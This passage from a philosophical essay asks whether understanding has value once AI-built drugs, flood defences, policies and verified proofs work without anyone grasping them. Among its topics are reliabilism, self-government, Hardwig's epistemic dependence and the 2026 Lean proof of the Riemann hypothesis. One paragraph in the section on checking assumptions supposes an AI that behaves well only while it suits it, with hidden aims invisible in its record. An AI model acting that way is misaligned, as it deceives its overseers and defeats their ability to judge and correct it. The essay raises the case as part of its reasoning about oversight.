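Each debt may be harmless alone and still cause trouble in combination. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy of an ordinary book about fly genetics on Amazon cost just over $1.7 million, and the price rose every day. Two sellers were setting their prices by fixed rules. One always charged 99.83 per cent of the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other always charged 127.059 per cent of the first seller's price, probably because he did not own the book and would have to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million in 44 rounds. Each rule made sense alone, and Eisen could explain their combined effect because both were simple multiplications. If opaque systems had set the prices, he could have watched them climb without learning which system to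 change.

Combinations also multiply faster than anyone can test them. Ten drugs can be combined in 45 pairs, or in 1,013 groups of two or more. Twenty drugs can be combined in more than a million groups. A chemist who knows how each drug works can set most of these aside, because drugs that act on unrelated processes are less likely to interfere with each other. Zittrain points out that when nobody knows how the drugs work, people often learn about bad combinations after the drugs are on sale.

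A gap in understanding can also pass from one system to the next. Astronomers study the black hole at the centre of our galaxy with simulations of hot gas in strong gravity, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that nobody fully understands why these simulations succeed or fail. A machine-learning method that relied on them would have the same problem, which Doboszewski and Elder regard as a bigger difficulty than the opacity of the machine learning itself.

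Zittrain suggests a public record of where people rely on answers they cannot explain. He also proposes that companies deposit copies of widely used data and algorithms with academic institutions, so that researchers can see which of those answers most urgently need explaining. Heidari and Mohseni would similarly require scientists to say in their papers when an argument rests on a result that nobody understands. Researchers would first try to explain the results whose failure would do the most harm.

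For each of these dangers, there is an assumption that would remove it.

| Danger without comprehension | Assumption that removes it |
|---|---|
| Errors pass unseen | Proven reliability: errors are no more common than in the understood future, and checks catch them as quickly |
| Nobody can repair failures | Backups: spare systems take over, and AI systems fix faults as promptly as engineers would |
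| New conditions bring surprises | Proven reliability in every condition that will actually arise |
| Skills die out | Preserved skills: enough people can still run older, simpler solutions |
| Bad aims go unnoticed | Checked aims: AI systems pursue what people would endorse |
| Debts combine | Proven reliability of all the solutions working together |

The assumption about skills has to be modest, because people who kept the skill of explaining every new drug and every new grid would be living in the understood future. People can instead keep the ability to manage without the new solutions, as a town might keep a few people who can run a hand pump. That would let them survive if the AI systems disappeared, though at a lower standard of living. The alternative is to assume that the systems never disappear.

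### Could anyone know that the assumptions hold?

A thought experiment can stipulate all this, but people living in the opaque future would want evidence. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) argues that people can have good evidence about a process without being able to follow it. The paper is about computer simulations that are opaque in Humphreys's sense, which raises the question of why anyone should believe their results. Its answer builds on Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, and the drinker need not know what happens inside.

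Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. Goldman asked only that the process be reliable, but Durán and Formanek also want researchers to give reasons for calling a simulation reliable. Researchers can check whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether its results match measurements, and whether differently built models agree. They can also look at how well the same techniques have worked before, and consult experts.

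Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Italy with two models, one that followed individual people and their contacts and one that followed travel between whole populations. The two models gave similar dates for the epidemic's peak, which is a good reason to believe the timing. But the share of people infected was 5 to 10 per cent higher in the second model.

The team could explain this gap, so they did not treat it as a sign of error. The second model assumed that people mix more evenly than they really do. So some of the confidence they gained from the comparison came from understanding the models. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak evidence by itself, but they say that experts choose a simulation's assumptions and decide which models are similar enough to compare. People in the opaque future would have no such experts, though they would still have measurements,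 past results and AI systems that checked one another. Durán later extended the account from simulations to other algorithms, so he presumably thinks that evidence from outside a system can do much to justify trusting its results.

Medicine gives some support to this view. The philosopher Alex London argues that tests of whether a treatment works have often been more trustworthy than theories of why it should. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and clinical trials eventually proved it wrong. Researchers also expected large doses of vitamins to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped one trial early because people who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development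 never win approval, although there is usually such a theory behind them.

London therefore thinks it is dangerous to insist on interpretable systems when an opaque one is more accurate. He also interprets the pneumonia network differently. He says it correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a question nobody had tested it on. He wants regulators to restrict each system to tasks where trials have shown it to be accurate, and to keep auditing it.

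London's cases show that a false theory can be worse than none, but they are not evidence against true theories. He accepts that explanations are a good basis for trust in structural engineering, where people know the causes fairly completely. Doctors in the understood future have true explanations as well as trials. Still, London makes a strong case that doctors could judge whether a drug works from trials alone.

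Trials work well for drugs because thousands of patients can take the same drug, and many of the results arrive quickly. Flood defences are harder to test. If serious failures happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. By the usual statistical standard, thirty faultless years therefore rule out only failure rates worse than about one a decade. Ruling out anything worse than one failure in a thousand years would take three thousand faultless years. People could instead watch 300 similar defences for ten years, but they would have to know that the defences were alike in the ways that matter, which is hard to judge without knowing how they work. Zittrain has a similar worry about relying on past success, which he compares to a chicken's belief that the kindly farmer will always bring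 food.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Paul Humphreys argues against reliabilism that a process may be right nearly every time and still make an error so serious that nobody should call it reliable. For example, a face-recognition system that helps the police find suspects might pick out an innocent person. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic theory but argue that the required success rate should depend on what is at stake.

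Schmidt and Blatt also point out that a reliable machine does not guarantee reliable beliefs. Their example is a robot that helps police search buildings for hazards such as dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". A developer would treat that label with caution, while an inexperienced officer might take it as certain, so the same output can lead the developer to a reliable belief and the officer to an unreliable one. Most users cannot assess such a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them, using industry standards and models of how the system is built. Certifiers in the opaque future could run tests, but they would have no intelligible model to consult.

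Doboszewski and Elder are optimistic about opaque methods, partly because imaging black holes is unusually hard. The data are sparse and nobody can visit the target, so if people can establish that an opaque method is reliable there, they can probably do so in easier fields. But the independent checks that Doboszewski and Elder require exist because astronomers already have imaging procedures that are not opaque. If all their methods were opaque, astronomers could not easily tell whether two AI systems that agreed had reached the answer independently or made the same mistake. Heidari and Mohseni similarly say that confirming the accuracy of AI in new areas needs "a check that does not rest wholly on the systems being checked".

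An AI system's aims are the hardest thing to check from results alone. A system that shares human aims and one that behaves well only while this suits it would have identical records until the second changed its behaviour. Understanding the solutions would help, because bad aims would usually have to show up somewhere in their design. Without that understanding, people could know that their drugs worked and be moderately confident that their flood defences would hold, but have very little evidence of what the AI systems were ultimately trying to do.

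The systems in the opaque future could be perfectly safe even if nobody could show it, but the people there would have less reason to feel safe than people in the understood future. To remove this difference too, suppose that a visitor whom both societies know to be infallible tells them that nothing will ever go seriously wrong. Anyone who still prefers the understood future needs a reason other than risk.

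### Choosing the goals and keeping a veto

One reason to want comprehension is that people may not really govern themselves under arrangements they cannot understand. Comprehension would then be part of self-government, just as knowing the rules is part of playing chess.

Heidari and Mohseni's argument from self-determination starts from the claim that a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue. They imagine an AI system that can predict an election's result with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner could not replace the election, because a winner's authority comes from the citizens' deliberation and votes. For the same reason, they would not let an AI system choose a society's research questions, even if it chose the same ones people would have chosen. People decide what they care about partly by arguing over it, and letting the system choose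 would leave out that debate.

This is a good argument for letting people choose the goals, but it doesn't show that they need to understand the means. The philosopher John Danaher argues that government by algorithm, or "algocracy", can threaten the legitimacy of public decisions if citizens can neither take part in them nor follow how they are made. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he includes opacity among the threats that automation poses to a flourishing life. He does not treat it as decisive, though, and the book defends a future in which people leave most work to machines and devote themselves to games and other pursuits they choose.

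To test the claim, imagine a country whose citizens choose every goal and can veto every measure, but where nobody understands how the measures work. The citizens vote to keep unemployment below 4 per cent without cutting the incomes of the poorest fifth. AI systems offer them several policy packages, with forecasts that are always right, and the citizens choose one or send them all back.

These citizens meet most of Heidari and Mohseni's conditions for human direction. They set the standards for judging proposals, they have real power to refuse, and they can give reasons for their choice, such as that one package costs pensioners less. Heidari and Mohseni even allow a community to set aside the demand for understanding in an emergency, if it decides this democratically and openly and tries to understand the results later. The demand for human direction still applies throughout. Heidari and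 Mohseni must therefore think that people can direct, at least for a while, something they do not understand. This is in tension with their claim that control without understanding is not self-determination, which they defend by saying that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.

The citizens can contest a package's effects, who bears its burdens, or the goal itself. London agrees that explanations help people see that an expert's decision is not arbitrary, but he thinks strict limits and proper testing can also protect them from domination, which means being at the mercy of someone else's arbitrary power. Accurate forecasts and a veto seem to offer the citizens similar protection.

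Citizens who judge an AI-built policy package by its forecast, without understanding how it works, are less likely to know what to ask. Every package has countless effects, and a forecast can list only some of them. Suppose one package keeps unemployment low by making it easy to dismiss workers, so that many families move to a new town every few years. If the forecast covers jobs and incomes but not how long people stay near their friends, nobody will veto the package for that reason. A citizen who knew how the package worked would probably think to ask about its effect on friendships.

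An AI system that knew people's values perfectly could add the missing effect to the forecast. But people also change their goals when they learn what it takes to reach them. Citizens who learned that their low unemployment depended on weak job protection might rather accept an unemployment rate of 5 per cent. If so, they need to know something about the means to choose their goals well, and the deliberation that Heidari and Mohseni want to protect has to include that knowledge.

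To govern themselves, citizens would have to know a policy's overall strategy and what burdens it places on whom, but not how the AI system calculated each tax rate. Most of the workings of their policies would still be opaque to them, but I doubt that their society would be any less self-governing.

 

In *Freedom at work*, the philosopher Vredenburgh (2022) argues that explanations of algorithms and their decisions have non-instrumental value. Workplaces and other institutions are central to people's lives, so people have to work out how to act within them and what attitude to take towards them. Explanations of how an institution is organised and what it does help people do this. A poster summarising her argument, *Alienation and the AI-Driven Workplace*, gives the example of someone who asks how to be a good teacher in an oppressive society.

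How much time a teacher should spend preparing her class for exams depends on what the school does. If its exams mostly sort children by their parents' wealth, she may decide to spend as little time on them as she can. If they are the only way for poor children to get ahead, she may drill her class every afternoon. In a future run on AI-built solutions that no human understands, she could choose her job freely, vote like everyone else and know that no child will come to harm, and still not know what she was taking part in.

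Zittrain imagines a world in which insurers, employers and universities use systems that make accurate but inscrutable decisions, and people ask their own AI assistants how to deal with them. An assistant might advise someone to stay at home today, wear blue, or volunteer at an animal shelter instead of a homeless shelter. The advice works, but an applicant who takes it learns nothing about what the university values, so she cannot decide whether she respects it.

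Vredenburgh's poster calls such explanations "valuable in themselves", but her claim rests on the part they play in living thoughtfully within one's institutions, so it is narrower than the claim that understanding has final value. It gives a patient no reason to want to know how her cancer drug works, since a drug is not an institution she takes part in. It also leaves open how much detail people need. If AI systems told the teacher truthfully what her school does and for whom, she could make up her mind without knowing how they wrote the timetable.

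### Once the risks are gone

Setting risk aside, self-government still gives people reason to object to a future in which they know nothing about how their policies and workplaces operate. It gives them much less reason to object to opaque drugs, flood defences and materials. The boundary is not sharp, because some technologies also affect who has power over whom. If only a central authority can run a certain kind of power grid, for example, citizens have reason to know that before they agree to it, but they do not need to know how the grid keeps its voltage steady.

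This suggests comparing the understood future with a milder opaque one. In it, people know the purpose, strategy and costs of every policy and institution well enough to argue about them and decide how to live with them. They also know everything relevant to who controls their technology. But nobody knows why any drug works, how any flood barrier holds, or what makes any new material strong. The infallible visitor has assured them that they are as safe as people in the understood future, and they seem to govern themselves just as well.

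Someone who still thinks the future in which people understand is better needs a reason other than danger or self-government. They have to say that it is good for people to know why the drug works, even if that knowledge will never cure another patient or change anyone's vote.

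## Depending on experts, and on things nobody understands

Most people who take a drug today could not say why it works, and few of them feel worse off for it. It is natural to conclude that people in the opaque future would be no worse off either. This is a parity argument, meaning one that treats two kinds of dependence as equal:

1. We already live by solutions that we do not understand.
2. Living this way costs us nothing that is valuable in itself.
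3. Living by AI-built solutions that no human understands is no different in any way that matters.
4. So people in the opaque future lose nothing that is valuable in itself.

The word "we" can mean each of us separately or all of us together, and part of the argument's appeal comes from switching between the two meanings. Each of us is ignorant of how nearly everything around us works, but for most things somebody knows. In the future the argument defends, no human would understand the AI-built solutions we depend on.

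### What each person takes on trust

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) opens with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine checking any one of these beliefs but not all of them, because there is too much evidence and some of it takes years of training to follow.

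Hardwig thinks such beliefs can still be rational. If a patient has good reasons to think that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, she has good reasons to accept it, even if she could not follow the doctor's reasoning. She can ask a second doctor about the first, but then she depends on the second doctor as well. The chain of people vouching for one another can be long, but it must end with someone who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a diagnosis just by finding out who believes it. Hardwig infers that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because someone who did so in every subject would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

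Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived "charmed" particles. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then examined more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charmed particles. One of the physicists told Hardwig that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained. The authors were all experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the theorists nor the experimentalists could have built the equipment.

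Hardwig argues that either a person can know such a team's result "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community knows it. He suspects that readers will find it easier to say that the community knows, because this preserves the old idea that knowing something requires understanding it.

In a 1917 lecture in Munich, the sociologist Max Weber said that a tram passenger, unless he happens to be a physicist, has no idea what makes the tram move and does not need to know as long as he can count on it. Weber thought that a hunter in a traditional society knows far more about his tools. In his view, modern people are different because they believe they could find out how the things around them work whenever they wished, since no mysterious forces are involved.

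Weber overestimated what an individual passenger could learn. Hardwig describes his own "losing struggle with freshman calculus" and doubts that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity, however long he tried. So when people say that they could find something out, they often mean that somebody could. Passengers in the opaque future could keep part of Weber's modern outlook, because they would know that an AI-designed tram obeys the laws of physics. But neither they nor anyone else could learn how it works.

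### Does ordinary ignorance cost anything?

Everyone lives among things they do not understand, and they may lose something by it. People do not miss understanding their trams, but they also do not miss a book they have never heard of, and that book might have been worth reading. If Ross is right that understanding is good in itself, a passenger who learned how the tram works would gain a small good, though she might sensibly prefer to spend the afternoon on something else. On this view, depending on experts and depending on things nobody understands both involve a loss. People accept the loss that comes with depending on experts because nobody can understand everything, just as nobody can read every book.

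Relying on experts also gives people time to understand other things. A physicist can study particles because someone else understands the accelerator. Imagine a town of 10,000 people that depends on 10,000 solutions, with each person understanding a different one. If AI systems replaced all of these with solutions that nobody understood, the number each person didn't understand would rise only from 9,999 to 10,000, but each person would go from understanding one thing the town depends on to understanding none.

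The example exaggerates, since many people would never study the solutions even in the future where humans understand them. But it shows why the parity argument can make a loss hard to see. A pharmacologist would notice a difference that a patient who never understood her drug would miss.

### When a group understands something

The usual reply to the parity argument is that AI-built solutions are different because a human understands how an ordinary drug works. But there may not be any one person who does. A chemist may know how the cancer drug binds to the faulty protein, a cell biologist how the protein drives cell division, and an immunologist how the body clears away the remains of dead cells. None of them could fully explain the drug, but together they could answer most questions about it. Philosophers call this collective understanding.

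Philosophers disagree about whether a group can literally understand something. If a group understands only what most of its members understand, then hardly any modern research team understands its own results. But if a group can understand something that its members do not, it is unclear who is doing the understanding. Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, conclude that only individuals understand, and that talk of a community's understanding is a loose way of describing how the community helps its members understand things. Malfatti (2025), in *The Social Fabric of Understanding*, stresses that people usually understand something because others have taught them, shared a perspective with them or arranged the world so that their efforts would succeed. She therefore calls understanding a social achievement. Her claim is about how people come to understand, so it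 could be true even if only individuals understand.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that a group can understand what no member fully grasps, but they repeat the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's warning that the idea becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything. Suppose an AI system produces a million-step derivation showing that a molecule will shrink a tumour, and a thousand chemists check a thousand steps each. Together they have followed every step, but even if they met in one room they could not say why the drug works, because each would know only that some lines follow from the lines before. The three specialists could do much better, because each understands a part of the mechanism and knows enough about the neighbouring parts to see where they join.

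So a reasonable test is whether the members, by talking to one another, could explain the drug and predict how a similar one would behave. Heidari and Mohseni ask for slightly more, because they want the ability to explain, predict and contest claims to be spread among human members and passed from each generation to the next. A society could have many well-trained scientists checking things and still fail this test for everything its AI systems had built.

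### Whether opaque AI raises a new problem

Scientists who depend on colleagues' work usually cannot check it themselves. According to Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, philosophers largely agree that scientists must therefore trust those colleagues, and not merely rely on them as one relies on a shelf. Only someone who can answer for what they do can be trusted in this sense. If an AI system is opaque by its nature, nobody can answer for everything that goes into its results, so the standard account of how scientists know things together no longer fits research that depends on it.

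Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies to Koskinen that there is no new problem. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Nobody can fully follow how it reaches a prediction, yet biologists depend on it. Ortmann argues that they need good evidence that the system is reliable for the task, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly, but do not have to trust the system as they would a colleague. *Living with Uncertainty*, another reply to Koskinen, adds that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even when humans do all the work.

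Ortmann's account fits Hardwig's chain well. A biologist relies on AlphaFold2 because she has good reasons to think that the people who tested it had good evidence, and the chain ends with those people. Scientists do not always meet this standard. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that researchers mostly take AlphaFold's individual predictions at face value in further modelling without testing them, for example in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. But this is a complaint about careless use, and more testing would answer it.

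Hardwig's chain concerns the evidence that something is true, not the explanation of why it is true. If a patient in the opaque future asks whether her drug works, her doctor can get the answer from the statistician who ran the trial. If she asks why it works, the doctor refers her to a chemist, who has only the millions of steps that the AI system printed out. So the parity argument holds for knowing that a solution works, but not for knowing why.

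Heidari and Mohseni answer Ortmann that established reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding, and that depending on something no human understands leaves a gap in what the community understands. They also consider the objection that science loses understanding all the time, since few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on and few researchers could work out by hand what their statistical software does. They reply that in such cases the understanding has usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers, specialists and teachers. Earlier tools also took over single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can take over the whole process, including the criticism.

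Much of Heidari and Mohseni's case rests on being able to question experts, hold them accountable and correct them. Those reasons concern risk and self-government, which were already set aside in the comparison of the two futures. Only the gap itself remains. Heidari and Mohseni have shown that it exists, but a defender of the parity argument can grant this and ask why anyone should mind if nothing ever goes wrong. Saying that science aims at understanding does not answer the question, because people can give up an aim without losing anything if what they were aiming at had no value of its own.

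### Solutions that no human could explain

Defenders of the parity argument can make a stronger reply by dropping the comparison with experts and pointing to solutions that nobody understood when people came to depend on them.

In October 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, gave ether to a patient while a surgeon operated on his neck. Within months surgeons in Europe were using ether, though nobody knew why it worked. Around 1900 two scientists independently noticed that the more easily a substance dissolves in olive oil, the more powerful an anaesthetic it tends to be. This suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In the 1980s researchers showed that anaesthetics can also act directly on a protein with no fat present, and others have since identified several proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics affect. Scientists still don't fully understand how these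 effects produce unconsciousness.

Lithium is an effective treatment for mania that was discovered through a mistaken theory. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in the body caused mania, and in the 1940s he injected guinea pigs with substances found in urine. He used a lithium salt because it dissolved well, and the animals became calm. He then gave lithium to ten patients with mania and reported in 1949 that they had improved. Doctors still prescribe it for bipolar disorder, and they check patients' blood regularly because a little too much is poisonous. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how it works but don't agree on which is right.

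People have relied on unexplained solutions for much longer than that. Bitter manioc is a root crop that can release cyanide when people eat it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for a couple of days before baking them. Boiling alone removes much of the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but manioc prepared this way can poison people slowly over many years. A cook who tested each step by leaving it out would therefore decide that most of them were unnecessary, and her family might fall ill long afterwards without anyone guessing why, so people did better if they followed the whole recipe.

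In a 1945 essay the economist Friedrich Hayek described market prices as something similar on a larger scale. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises and people all over the world use less of it. They do not need to know which happened, and most never find out. Hayek thought this was the great merit of prices, because the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little about his or her own business, and no central planner could collect them. Weber had told his audience in 1917 that even the economists in the hall would disagree about why money sometimes buys more and sometimes less.

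These cases show that people sometimes live by things nobody fully understands, but they were not equally ignorant in each case. Victorian surgeons did not know how ether worked, but they knew what it was for and had good evidence that it was effective. Economists can explain in general why a shortage raises prices, although nobody can list everything that determines today's price of tin. The manioc cooks were in a worse position than doctors in the opaque future, because they probably did not know that some of their steps protected them from a slow poison.

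*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts Henrich's point that people can pass on a good technique without knowing why it works, but adds that they usually need to know why in order to adapt it when circumstances change. It borrows a comparison from Plato, in which a traveller who knows which road leads to the town of Larissa will get there, but one who also knows why it leads there is better placed. For example, Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian recipes, and badly prepared manioc still poisons people in parts of Africa. In the opaque future, however, AI systems would adapt every recipe in time. The better-informed traveller would then have no practical advantage, and the only remaining difference would be that one traveller knows why and the other does not.

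### The wheel that improved

If a recipe can work well without its cooks understanding why, there should be some process that improves solutions without improving anyone's understanding of them. Maxime Derex and his colleagues tried to produce such a process in a laboratory in Lille. They gave university students a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each spoke that could be set in any of 12 positions. The students had to find the setting that made the wheel roll fastest down a one-metre sloping track. Two things determine its speed. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and a wheel with its weight slightly off centre, in the right direction, gets a better start.

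The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student. Their pay depended partly on how well the next student did. Afterwards, as a test of understanding, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

Across 14 chains, the wheel's average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour on the first student's last try to 145.7 on the fifth student's. That was close to the fastest possible speed of about 154, even though each chain could try at most 25 of the 20,736 possible settings. But the students' understanding did not improve. The first students scored an average of 4.60 out of 10 on the test of understanding, and the fifth students scored 4.47.

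In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the other chains. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that mentioned both factors that matter. Those who inherited a theory about one factor mostly experimented with that factor. They ended up understanding it better than students who had inherited no theory, but they understood the other factor worse.

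In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the study in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains, all of whom wrote theories for the next person. The wheels again got faster, and the theories, which the researchers marked out of four, improved by about 0.4 points with each participant up to the fourth. The fifth wrote worse ones, perhaps because they knew nobody would read them. Better theories went with faster wheels, but scores on the prediction test were related to neither. The researchers think the test was flawed because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. They also report that a team in Lyon, using a version of the same experiment, found that people's ability to reason about how things work mattered.

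So the students in Lille may have understood more than the test detected. The wheels still probably improved faster than the students' understanding, and *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, an article on experiments of this kind, reports that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for such progress. But the researchers could mark the answers only because physicists understand the wheel completely. The experiment shows how people can come to depend on a solution that its improvers do not understand, but not what it is like when nobody else understands it either, as was the case for the manioc cooks.

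### Scale, permanence and the chance of learning later

When surgeons adopted ether, nobody lost any understanding, because nobody had ever understood how it worked. People gained painless operations and the interesting question of how ether worked. Likewise, nobody would lose understanding if an AI system invented a new drug that no human understood. But understanding would be lost if AI systems replaced a power grid that engineers understood with one that nobody did. The engineers could still understand the old grid, as some people today understand steam engines, but they would no longer understand the grid that powered their homes.

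The historical cases show that a life among some unexplained things can be very good. They don't settle whether things would have gone better still if people had understood ether from the start, which is the kind of question the two futures raise. If someone had explained the chemistry of cyanide to a manioc cook, and it had changed nothing about her cooking or her health, many people would say that she had gained something, but few of them would say that her life had been poor before. These views are consistent, because a person can lack a good thing without being badly off.

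A defender of human understanding might say that the opaque future differs in scale. Ether and lithium were exceptions in a world where people understood most of their tools, whereas in the opaque future everything people depend on would be like ether. But if depending on one unexplained drug involves no loss at all, a thousand such cases don't add up to a loss either. So either each case involves a small loss and the losses add up, or the value lies in a person's understanding of her surroundings as a whole. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. On that view, a few gaps in understanding might do almost no harm even if a complete lack of it would do great harm, much as a reader can miss several words on a page and still follow the story.

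This seems the most promising explanation of why people are troubled by a future full of solutions nobody understands but not by lithium. But it also limits the complaint, because people who still know their physics and biology may keep most of the story. If AI systems could explain even half of their solutions, the future might be nearly as good as one in which people understood everything.

It is harder to tell whether a gap in understanding is permanent. Humphreys described two kinds of opacity, and Boge and his co-author Paul Grünke add a third, in which nobody could know everything relevant about a process. Ether in 1846 was only unexplained, and relativity may be permanently beyond Hardwig without being beyond physicists. According to *Starting at Go*, an article on AlphaFold, X-rays also transformed medicine long before quantum mechanics explained them, and similar insights may one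 day follow about how proteins fold. Jeannot fears that theories produced by AI could be different, because scientists might need AI systems to explain the theories as well as to generate them. He sees no obvious way out of that dependence. But people would have no way out only if the explanations failed. If the explanations succeeded, people would understand the theories, as they would after learning them from a human teacher.

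It is also unclear to whom the permanence of ignorance matters. A surgeon who used ether throughout his career and died in 1880 never learned why it worked, so his ignorance was as permanent as that of someone relying on an AI-built solution that nobody will ever understand. If understanding is good for the person who has it, later discoveries did nothing for him. They matter only to someone who cares about what humanity understands over its whole history, as Heidari and Mohseni do when they ask for understanding that lasts from one generation to the next. For such a person, a century and a half of ignorance about anaesthetics is a short gap, but permanent ignorance is a real defect.

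That leaves Weber's idea that what counts is being able to find out. Suppose two tram passengers never wonder how the tram works. One could have learned it from a manual in the city library, while the other lives in the opaque future, where nobody could write such a manual. They have the same thoughts and feelings, and it is hard to see what the unread manual adds to the first passenger's life. The chance to learn seems to matter only because it can lead to learning, so it matters mainly to people who would use it. They may be a small minority, but if one person in a thousand in the understood future learned how some drug or power grid works, that would be eight million people in a world of eight billion, and in the opaque future none of them could.

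## Mathematics in 2026: results verified but not understood

Ether and lithium are poor tests of whether understanding is valuable in itself, because a doctor who does not know how a drug works also has reason to worry about what else it may do. Mathematics is a better test. A traditional proof shows that a statement is true and lets a reader see why. Formal verification, in which a computer checks that every step follows by fixed logical rules, can show that a statement is true without showing why. Once a theorem has passed such a check, few people doubt it, and it endangers nobody and affects no election. If people still feel that something is missing, it is probably neither safety nor self-government. In November 2026, the most famous open problem in mathematics received a solution that had been verified but not understood.

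### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician first defines a number *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k*. Then she states the theorem and gives the proof. If *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*), so *k* + *m* is the whole number that the definition requires. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that each line follows from the definitions and earlier lines by a permitted rule. Later proofs can cite this theorem, so long proofs are built from small ones. They all rest on three axioms, which are assumptions that mathematicians accept without proof.

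The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so people can rely on a checked proof even if it came from an AI system that often makes mistakes. Because the kernel could have a bug, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to turn up in all of them (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

Until recently, people usually understood a proof before they formalised it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem, which states how quickly prime numbers thin out. Whoever drew up the project's "blueprint", a map of every statement in the proof and how they depend on one another, had to understand the whole proof. Software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend volunteered to prove single pieces, which they could do without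 understanding the rest.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the software company noze, lists some things that a Lean check leaves open. A file can add its own axiom and so assume what it should prove. It can contain a placeholder that lets an unproved step through. It can also hand part of the checking to a program much larger than Lean's kernel. Simple commands expose all three, but only a person can judge whether the formal statement matches its title. Every function in Lean must give a value for every input, so 1 divided by 0 is 0 and, for counting numbers, 3 − 5 is also 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove.

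A certificate also doesn't show why a theorem holds. The kernel would accept a roundabout, ten-thousand-line proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, just as it accepts the short one. The short proof explains the result because a reader can see that two heaps of pairs make a larger heap of pairs.

### Seventeen million lines

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral li(*x*), is too high there by about 130. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*:

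|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| ≤ *C* · √*x* · log *x*

Here π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and *C* is a fixed number. Riemann himself wrote about the zeta function, which is defined by the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for some values of *s* and can be extended to almost every complex number. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and he proposed that all its other zeros lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2.

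Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. They had also proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then", the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI system. He also claimed to have proved a generalised version that covers a family of related functions. Instead of a mathematical paper, he released a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files.

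The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of formal mathematics, declared the proof valid. Techno-Science (2026) reports that the checkers confirmed that all the files compiled, that the theorem matched the original hypothesis and that the proof assumed nothing extra. They could compare the theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that was in Mathlib before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the work that added this statement and the zeta function in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement leaves out the point *s* = 1, where the actual zeta function has no finite value but Lean's version must have one.

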